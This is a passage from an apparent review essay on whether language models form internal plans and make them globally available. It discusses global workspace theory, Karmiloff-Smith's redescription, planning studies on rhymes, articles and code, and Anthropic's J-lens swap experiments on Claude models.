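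Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), note that it is uncertain whether even the human brain has separate modules and a single broadcast. They add that a system could have states it can report and reason with that become usable through many unrelated mechanisms, with no common bottleneck. So if a model's planned words did not compete for entry or switch on suddenly, that would count against a workspace of Baars's kind, but the words might still be available to the whole model.

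### Having a plan available without monitoring it

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider call global availability C1, and distinguish it from *self-monitoring*, or C2, which is a system's ability to obtain information about its own processing. People use self-monitoring when they judge how sure they are of an answer, notice that they have just made a mistake, or tell something they saw from something they imagined. (Olivia Carter and colleagues, Block among them, replied in a letter that neither ability is necessary or sufficient for experience, but this does not affect the distinction.)

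In people, availability and monitoring can occur separately. A person can vividly recall a false memory, describe it and act on it without an accurate sense of how reliable it is. Conversely, typists slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they don't notice the mistake, so some process has detected an error that they can't report.

A plan could similarly be available without being monitored. Suppose the model can answer that "stone" rhymes with "moan" and that a stone would sink in a pond, and both answers depend on the planning state. The model still might not represent "stone" as the word it is going to write. It could misclassify it as a word the user had mentioned, or have no estimate of how likely the line is to end that way. Representing "stone" as its planned ending, rather than just as a word, requires some self-monitoring. Conversely, a model might detect that a line is going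 wrong and become less certain about its next word, yet be unable to identify which ending is causing the problem.

### From knowledge in a system to knowledge to the system

These theories describe information that is already available, but they don't explain how a state that serves one task could come to serve others. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that children go through such a change repeatedly. In *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism*, she describes an experiment in which she watched children balance blocks. She was less interested in whether they succeeded than in their "theories-in-action", the implicit ideas behind their sequences of moves.

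Counting illustrates what Karmiloff-Smith called *representational redescription*, in which the mind takes something it already represents and represents it again in a more usable form. A small child who counts three buttons and then seven performs more counting actions for the seven. The child's actions therefore contain the information that seven is more than three, but at first the child may be unable to use it for anything except counting. With repetition, the child comes to represent the relative sizes of numbers more explicitly and can then compare them without counting.

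In 1993 she and the philosopher Andy Clark applied the idea to neural networks in a paper called "The Cognizer's Innards". A trained network may perform very well because it combines everything it has learned about a subject into one structure, but this makes it almost impossible to take out one piece and use it elsewhere. They described such a network's knowledge as knowledge "in the system" that is not yet knowledge "to the system". Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, compares it to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest for an excellent evolutionary reason that it knows nothing about.

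Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a system could make a simplified copy of its network and build new representations from the copy while the original kept working. They thought this ability came before language and made language possible. Dennett suspected that it depended on language to an important degree. He imagined a child who repeats "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before understanding the words, and who gradually turns such phrases into labels that she can store, compare and think about. A polar bear knows how to deal with snow in many conditions, but on his view it can't consider snow in general, because it has no such label. Dennett also warned against exaggerating how closely practical knowledge is tied to the task it was learned for, since a trained pianist will probably find the pedals of an organ easier than a beginner would, even though she has practised only with her hands.

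A language model may still need redescription even though its planning state already stands for a word, because a label is only useful to a system that can use it in more than one task. The state for "stone" could be so closely tied to writing the current line that the model can't use that state to answer a question about stones, although it easily answers such questions when they appear in the prompt.

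### Three grades of availability

Information can be "available" in three ways, which the driver illustrates. The fuel light is on her mind and is affecting what she says, where she looks and which way she turns, so this information is *in use* across the system. She isn't thinking about her destination, her sister's house, but she could tell a passenger at once or use it to choose a route, so it is *ready for use*. She has probably never considered how many windows the house has, but she could picture the front and count them. That information is only *recruitable*, because it becomes usable when a task calls for it and she does some work to extract it.

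In the theory of Dehaene and his colleagues, information must be in use to be conscious, while Block's original definition required it to be ready for use. Neither covers the windows, yet we would hesitate to say that the driver knew how many there were before she counted. For the same reason, we should be careful about saying that a model knows its planned word when it can name the word only after special preparation. In an example from Dehaene and Naccache, Claude tracks how many characters it has written in a line, which helps it predict line breaks, but the count becomes more widely available within the model only when a task requires it.

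Researchers can use the structure of a transformer to tell these cases apart. No position can draw on later ones, so a question inserted halfway through the line can't change anything the model computed before it. If the model can answer an unexpected question about its plan, and the answer changes when researchers swap the planning state, then the information was already there in a form the model could use to answer. If it succeeds only when told about the question in advance, the warning has probably made it prepare something extra. Some doubt remains even when the question is unexpected, because the model may need several layers of new computation to turn the state into an answer, much as the driver has to count.

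### Three tests for a plan

We can turn these ideas into tests that don't depend on any one theory. The tests are easiest to interpret if the question comes without warning and researchers repeat each test after swapping "stone" for "bone" in the planning state.

The report test checks for access, Stich's first mark. To pass, the model has to name the word it is planning to produce, and its answer has to change with the swap.

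*Use in unrelated reasoning.* We ask the model a question that had no role in writing the line, such as whether the thing named by the last word could once have been part of an animal. The answer should be no for "stone" and yes for "bone". The model must answer without first writing the word down, because otherwise it could reason from what it wrote, like the blindsight patient reasoning from his own guess.

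In the correction test, we ask the model to end on a word other than the one it had planned. It passes if it avoids "stone" when that was the planned word, but avoids "bone" and no longer avoids "stone" after we swap the planned word to "bone". Telling it not to write "stone" would be a much weaker test, because it could comply by making a new plan from the text without consulting the old one.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. A blindsight patient gives a kind of report when he says "vertical", but he can't use the line's orientation as a premise until he hears himself say it. A chimpanzee may be able to reason with information it has no words to report. Stoljar imagines trying to write a philosophy paper and becoming obsessed with the beak of the parrot on the Tintin cover. He could describe the beak and draw conclusions about it, but he couldn't stop thinking about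 it. A model could likewise be able to name a rhyme and reason about it, but be unable to set it aside. The typists who slow down after unnoticed errors have part of what correction requires, but they can't report the errors.

Report is the most convenient of the three. A single question can reveal which word a model has in mind, whereas a yes-or-no answer about animals leaves many possibilities open. In people, report is also good evidence of wider availability, and Dehaene and colleagues say that information a person can put into words is necessarily available to other processes. Block agreed that report is often the best practical guide, but gave it the least weight of his three conditions. Report can miss information the system has, and asking for it can interfere. Some patients with alexia, who can read only letter by letter, guess better about a word shown for a quarter of a second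 than about one shown for two seconds, perhaps because the longer time tempts them to try to read it.

Planned words raise a further difficulty that hardly arises with lines and fuel lights. The state for "stone" normally makes the model write "stone", which is also the correct answer to the question. The state might therefore produce the right report even if the model can't use it more widely. Psychologists met the same problem in studies of memory. People who have counted the vowels in a list of words may remember none of them, yet if "reason" was on the list, they are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason". The psychologist Larry Jacoby dealt with this by also asking people to avoid the words they had seen. Someone who remembers "reason" can then choose "ready", while someone whom the word influences only automatically will tend to write "reason" anyway. The correction test works in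 the same way. If a model names "stone" when asked but can't avoid it on request, it may have passed the report test only because the state was already making it write the word.

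## Which internal states of language models work as plans?

All of these tests require a planning state, and researchers disagree about how often language models form one. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism and report it in models with only one billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it is not universal. The two-billion-parameter model in that study sometimes planned and sometimes *improvised*, choosing each word only when it had to write it. Both groups tested rhyming verse, and Maar's group also tested question answering while the other tested programming. The two groups also defined a plan differently.

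### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen require the same state to cause both a later word (forward planning) and the words that set it up (backward planning). For forward planning, if a model has read $n$ tokens, the planned word must come at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. This excludes the next token, which any model has to represent in some way just before writing it. For backward planning, the words before the planned one must license it, or make it fit, as "an" does for "accountant" but not for "biologist".

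Other researchers accept decoding the later word as evidence of planning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), for instance, counts a model as planning if its internal vectors predict any of the variation in its later tokens. On a task of generating random samples, almost every layer of two models met that standard. Hanna and Ameisen would not accept this evidence, because a model may never use the information a probe decodes.

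A probe can also succeed by inferring the answer from other information in the model's activity. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model choosing between paths also represents the paths it rejects. A probe could apparently read a rejected path from the model's activity, but it could have identified the chosen path and eliminated it. In a redesigned test without this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, not clearly better than guessing. Probing couplets has a similar weakness. If the vector at the line break records that the first line ended in "fright", a probe can learn that such couplets tend to end in "night", even if the model has not yet represented any ending.

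### How "accountant" produces "an"

In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, the model must choose between "a" and "an". It reads an example about a biologist and then continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model must write "an" before the word that requires it. A model that ignored the upcoming noun would do best to write "a", which is much more common.

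Hanna and Ameisen gave the task to five models of the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6B to 14B. To see what happened inside the models, they used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that imitate the part of a layer that processes each position separately. A transcoder expresses the layer's activity as many *features*, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature ideally responds to a single concept. They could then trace how each active feature affected the others and the scores for the next token. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". These fed into features for saying a word that begins with "acc", which activated features for saying "an".

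When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples a model had answered correctly, the probability of the correct article fell. When they multiplied the features by five in examples it had answered incorrectly, that probability rose sharply, but boosting random features did not help. Both effects appeared almost only where the answer was "an", presumably because a model needs no plan to write "a".

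The planning features for "accountant" must exert much of their influence on "an" through the features for saying "an", rather than directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features again while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and the boost did harm as often as good. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and has begun to write it. To address this, they used a second task, in which the model reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and should continue "is 1". It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a unit.

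Success depended on model size. The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models came in between. They also had planning features, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. On the task with the dogs, models below 14B could work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog".

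Even small models can do part of this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined three models with between 1B and 3B parameters. They found that the models forecast the coming word just before the article and use its first sound to choose between "a" and "an". In one experiment, they put a made-up word into a Chinese sentence and asked for an English translation. When they varied only the component of the word's vector that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds, the models' preference moved from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised the article for a made-up word. But the prompt supplied the noun, whereas the Qwen-3 models had to infer "accountant" from a description. A small model may be able to prepare for a noun in the prompt even if it cannot yet reliably prepare for one it has to infer.

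### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The plan for "accountant" reaches only one word ahead. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a whole line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of its own line, the sound of "grab it" activated rhyme features. These activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so the plan at that stage held two possible endings.

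When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. They also traced the word "like" in the original line and found that the "rabbit" features had promoted comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". One state therefore helped to cause both the last word and an earlier word that prepared for it, which satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

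The researchers suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" at different positions in the prompt, one at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended on the added word in 70% of cases. With "green" added after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but mentions a meadow, so "green" makes sense.

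The 70% figure measures how well an inserted state can control a line, not how often the model forms such a state on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Where the rhyme comes from

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at sizes up to 70B. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word. Probes at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme, did far better than similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes also did clearly better than probes at the first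 position of the second line.

Ma and Rui then tried patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. While a model completed the "fright" couplet, they replaced its vector at the line break with the one from the "fear" couplet, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". Over five such pairs, patching the best layer of Gemma-3-27B produced the substituted rhyme at a rate of 0.63, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although probes could detect the rhyme there too.

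Replacing the vector at "fright" itself did change the rhyme in those two models. This doesn't require a plan, because the replacement makes the model behave as if the first line had ended differently, and the model can attend to that word when it produces the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen traced such a process in Qwen-3 14B, which followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active, and attention carried over the sound of "stayed" from the first line.

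In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, replacing the vector at the last word redirects the rhyme only in the early layers. From about layer 30 of 62, replacing the vector at the line break redirects it instead. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer between these two positions to five attention heads. Replacing only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break still redirected the rhyme in 57% of lines.

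This is evidence only of forward planning, because the prompts already supplied the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui counted only the rhyme. They also acknowledge that the state at the line break might have an effect only when a researcher inserts it. An experiment by Maar and colleagues makes that less likely. They prevented Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model still planned well when it could attend to one of them, but did badly without either. The line break therefore seems to carry enough of the model's own information to produce a rhyme.

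In much smaller models, the vector at the line break seems not to affect the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied four such models, with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break usually made the model start the next line with that word (703 of 720 lines in one version of the experiment) but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the whole vector at the line break, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with one from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin does not think this refutes the "rabbit" result, because he estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger.

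### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions on couplets. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for that line's rhyme and strengthened features for a different rhyme. The larger Qwen-3 models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of lines. This is a moderate success for forward planning, given that the 14B model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time before the intervention.

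Steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes did not necessarily prepare for the new rhyme. To test whether they did, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the altered one, then had the model finish both while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even the larger models they studied seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

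Maar and colleagues got a more positive answer from a different test. They took lines that a model had written to complete a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the couplet's first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to aim for, so if it still tended to choose a word like "trick", the rest of the line must have favoured that ending. All the models did this more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly.

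Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme while it chose its last word, and strong steering could hide a small difference between the two lines. Maar and colleagues removed the steering, so their test would detect slight preparation, but it can't show when the preparation began. If a model settles on "night" two words before the end and writes "in the", those two words will favour "night" even if nothing earlier in the line prepared for it.

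Hanna and Ameisen found a few such features in Qwen-3 14B, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered models with such features in simple children's stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases that fit, such as "had a recurring dream", and larger models did so more often. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward also have most of their effect towards the end of the line. The evidence from open models therefore favours short-range preparation over a plan that governs the whole line.

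### Why the verdicts differ

The choice of model matters. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the same line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so this model improvised where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. Size is probably part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because Maar and colleagues report that steering at the line break works well in Gemma2 9B, while Ma and Rui found no effect there in the larger Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. Nobody has yet explained how the models that show planning differ from those that don't.

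The same model can also plan on one task and not on another. Qwen-3 14B plans when choosing between "a" and "an", but not when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, wherever it reduces their prediction errors most. That would explain the difference, since articles that depend on the next word are far more common in text than couplets.

Nainani and colleagues found variation even within programming. They counted a feature as planning only if it favoured a later token and suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later token from the output. Of 60 problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They left the other 36 unclassified, for example because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The proportion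 of planning could therefore be much higher or lower than 13 in 60.

One of the 13 was a function to sort pairs by their second item, which in Python requires the index 1 late in the line. Features for "1" were active as early as the word "sorted". Suppressing these features made the model close the bracket where it would have written a comma, leaving no room for the index. Another of the 13 is less convincing. The model calculates a tetrahedral number with a formula containing "n+2", and Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" back to a feature in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. But the model reads "find" before the words that specify what to find, and its computation at each position can't use later words, so that feature can't yet be part of a plan for the formula.

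Before instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests), the same model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned even when it failed. On the tetrahedral numbers, it was planning both a correct formula and a wrong one at the same time, and it wrote the correct program when the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong formula.

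Most of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues call planning universal. For couplets, their evidence is mainly that steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 of their models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui's findings are very similar, but they describe a model that responds only to steering at the last word as relying on that word rather than on a plan at the line break. The two groups mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether a stored sound that the model will later rhyme with is already a plan.

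They also differ over what the model plans. Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards a whole family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight". When they tried to make a model choose "night" over "light", the probability shifted by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. If a model has planned only a rhyme sound, it has no particular word to report yet, so failing to name one would not show that it lacked access to its plan.

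Maar and colleagues' experiment with questions shows how a lenient measure can find planning in small models. They steered 23 models from one answer to another, for example from "an eye" to "a heart", and the articles shifted in the right direction in all of them. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a", but changing how often a model uses each article is easier than getting it to choose the correct one. Maar and colleagues' prompts also began with the sample answers "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which showed the models both articles.

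The steering vector might also change the article and the noun separately, without the noun's state causing the article. Maar and colleagues made the vector by subtracting the average activity for one answer from the average for the other, so it contains everything that differs between them, which could include a preference for "a" or "an" that the model has already computed. Hanna and Ameisen's separate features for "accountant" and "an" avoid this problem. Jacopin adds that the size of such vectors varies about tenfold between models, so the fixed multiplier that Maar and colleagues used steers some models much more strongly than others.

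### Three grades of evidence

We can grade a state by what researchers have shown it to do. In the lowest grade, the state contains information about a later word but plays no part in producing it. The line break in Gemma 2 2B is an example. Jacopin found that its vector differed according to the word that the next line had to rhyme with, but swapping one vector for another did not change the rhyme. A good probe is enough to establish this grade, but Sion points out that a probe that finds nothing does not prove that the information is absent.

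A state of the second grade causes the later word, which only an intervention can show. On Ma and Rui's evidence, the state at the line break in Gemma-3-27B is in this grade. So are the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models, which could change the end of a line without making the rest of the line lead up to it.

The third grade requires the same state to also shape the words before the planned one. The state for "accountant" shaped "an", the state for "rabbit" shaped "like", and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the state for "fight" shaped "coming". Such a state is a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's full sense, but it may be useful only for writing. Kim and Lee's models used the first sound of a coming word to choose its article, but this ability was separate from the ability to answer direct questions about how words sound.

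## Do language models keep some contents available and process the rest automatically?

A planning state that only helps to write the next few words would resemble the information behind a blindsight patient's guesses. To find out whether planned words are like this, we first need to know whether language models have any contents that are more widely usable, and how to find them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, is the most direct attempt to answer these questions. This study, which also turned "coming fight" into "morning light", looked for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, then tested whether the model also reasons with them.

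### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Suppose we nudge a vector in the residual stream very slightly, at one layer and one position. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vectors at that position and later ones, which changes the scores of the words the model might write. If the nudge is small enough, the change is proportional to it, and a single table of numbers describes how one depends on the other. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians for a thousand passages of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models learn from, and averaged them. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $f_s$ is the vector after the last layer at position $s$, which may be the same position or a later one, the result is

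$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; s \ge t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

This gives one table for each layer. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*.

They average because a state's effect in any one passage depends on what is needed there. The invented numbers below show how much a small push along one direction might raise the scores of three words.

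| Passage | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the number of legs | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| A riddle whose answer is the animal | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| A description of a cobweb | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Using the average, we identify this state as "spider", the word it makes the model more likely to say in general. If we looked only at the question about legs, we would conclude that the state means "eight".

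To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

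The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, which amounts to assuming that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one. It works well in late layers but badly in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns a table for each layer by trying to match the model's final output, and tends to give the answer rather than the intermediate steps. On one question that the model answered by way of the unspoken word "Mars", the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". (The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, however many the model has.) Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that a table fitted to the output includes whatever the model usually goes on to compute from a state, whereas the tiny nudge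 used for the J-lens is too small to set off that computation.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of its layers, the J-lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it gives words for topics, judgements and intermediate results, which often persist over several positions. In the last few layers, it gives the token the model is about to write.

### The J-space and the swap

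Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, which the researchers call its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so some mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce any activation whatsoever. To pick out a special part of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few J-lens vectors at once, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts:

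$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The *J-space* is the set of points that such a short sum can reach exactly. An activation's J-space part is the nearest of these points, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and that point. The J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Both parts are patterns across the same numbers, so the J-space part is not a separate region of the network.

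J-lens vectors overlap, so a swap takes more care than exchanging two entries in a list. To replace "soccer" with "rugby", the researchers find the amounts $c_s$ and $c_r$ of the two J-lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_r$ that best fit the activation, and exchange them:

$$h' = h + (c_r - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_r)\,v_r$$

If the activation contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap removes 4 units of "soccer" and adds 4 of "rugby". It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

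### Is the J-space special for report?

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and Claude said "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, Claude said "Rugby". This edit would not have changed the answer if the J-space were only a record of a choice made elsewhere, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, the swap moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 88% of trials.

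The method nearly guarantees that result, since the J-lens selects vectors by their tendency to make the model say a word. A representation of rugby outside the J-space might have worked just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The remainder held about 93% of the variance, so most of what distinguished one concept from the others lay outside the J-space.

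The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Even that 5% seems to depend on the J-space, because later layers can derive the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, the effect fell to zero.

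A second experiment shows that adding a J-lens vector doesn't simply make Claude write the corresponding word. The researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activity, and added the vector for "lightning" while Claude was reading that message. Claude did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it identified the thought, so the word was, in Block's term, poised for report.

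### Does the model reason with it?

A model can report a state without being able to use it in reasoning, so the researchers tested questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider and that spiders have eight legs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

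On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step produced the matching answer on 70% of trials in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This swap worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the swap worked because the vector for "ant" already contains a little of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

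Gurnee and colleagues repeated the splitting test on 90 questions. They made a vector for each middle step by averaging the model's activity on prompts that hinted at the step in different ways and asked different things about it. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. The table compares the results with those for naming an item.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer comes first |
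|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the separately made vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with re-entry into the J-space blocked | 0% | 6% |

The remainder matters more for reasoning than for report, since 28% is substantial. The drop to 6% suggests that most of this effect also passes through the J-space. But the block keeps the original concept's J-space amounts in place, so the original "spider" may also be outweighing the new "ant" in the remainder. Either way, the model's answer mostly follows the J-space when it conflicts with the remainder.

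In longer calculations, the J-lens shows several steps in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" on Opus 4.5, it ranked 21 highest at about layer 71, 42 roughly eight layers later, and 49 near the end. The model wrote only 49.

The middle step can also be a decision. In another experiment, the model read about a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and about whether the last result had made it happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat A or switch to B, and answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only words for the appropriate one, such as "repeat" or "switch", were strong in the J-lens at the end of the prompt. Swapping "repeat" for "switch", or the reverse, changed the answer to the other letter. Nanda found this especially convincing because there is no obvious reason to represent "switch" at a full stop unless the model will use it to choose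 a letter.

### Can one state serve many purposes?

According to Evans, the rat does not believe its food is poisonous, because the rat's state serves only one project. To test whether contents of the J-space serve more than one, the researchers gave the model several sentences about France and replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space each time. The model then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. If each answer relied on its own copy of the country, the same swap would not have changed all three.

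The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four different questions for each. The new answer came first on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by category. Country swaps succeeded on 42 of 48 trials, month swaps less often and animal swaps rarely. Number-word swaps failed on all 48 trials at normal strength.

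Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, leaving little to swap. For small numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either do this arithmetic outside the J-space or represent the numbers in a usable form that doesn't line up with the vectors for their words. If the second explanation is right, the model may have a widely usable state that the J-lens has not found, even when a swap fails.

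The network's connections fit the idea that some contents are widely shared. The part of each layer that processes each position separately amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Anthropic says that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-lens vectors as to ordinary patterns. A small group of attention heads also carries J-space contents between positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model reported a planted thought fell from 54% to 9%, but its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

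### What works without the J-space?

The clearest evidence that some processing bypasses the J-space comes from eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. The researchers asked Claude different questions about a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed each question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
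| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, after a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language followed the swap on nearly every trial, while how it continued the text and detected a foreign sentence hardly changed. All these tasks require information about the language, but the model seems to get it in different ways. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still use the Spanish words when it continued the passage. The contrast still holds, but we can't tell from the experiment where the model stores the information it uses to write Spanish.

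The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap didn't affect, so a word's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it there. Information can also guide the text without entering the J-space. When the researchers asked Claude for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model read the same passage. The count of characters in a line follows the same pattern.

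The model can also put a label in the J-space without changing its underlying representation of the text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But a probe for Python code with its J-space part removed hardly moved, although real Python code shifted it a great deal. It seems that the instruction changed what the model was ready to say about the code, but not the features it uses to process the code.

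To see what the model could do without these contents, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still write its next word. The model's predictions on ordinary text mostly stayed the same, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they used the widest band.

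They then tried fourteen tasks. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. On seven others, it fell well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5:

- decoding a simple cipher
- completing analogies
- summarising
- answering trivia questions
- multi-step reasoning
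- translation
- writing sonnets

The last two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the intermediate results were then on the page.

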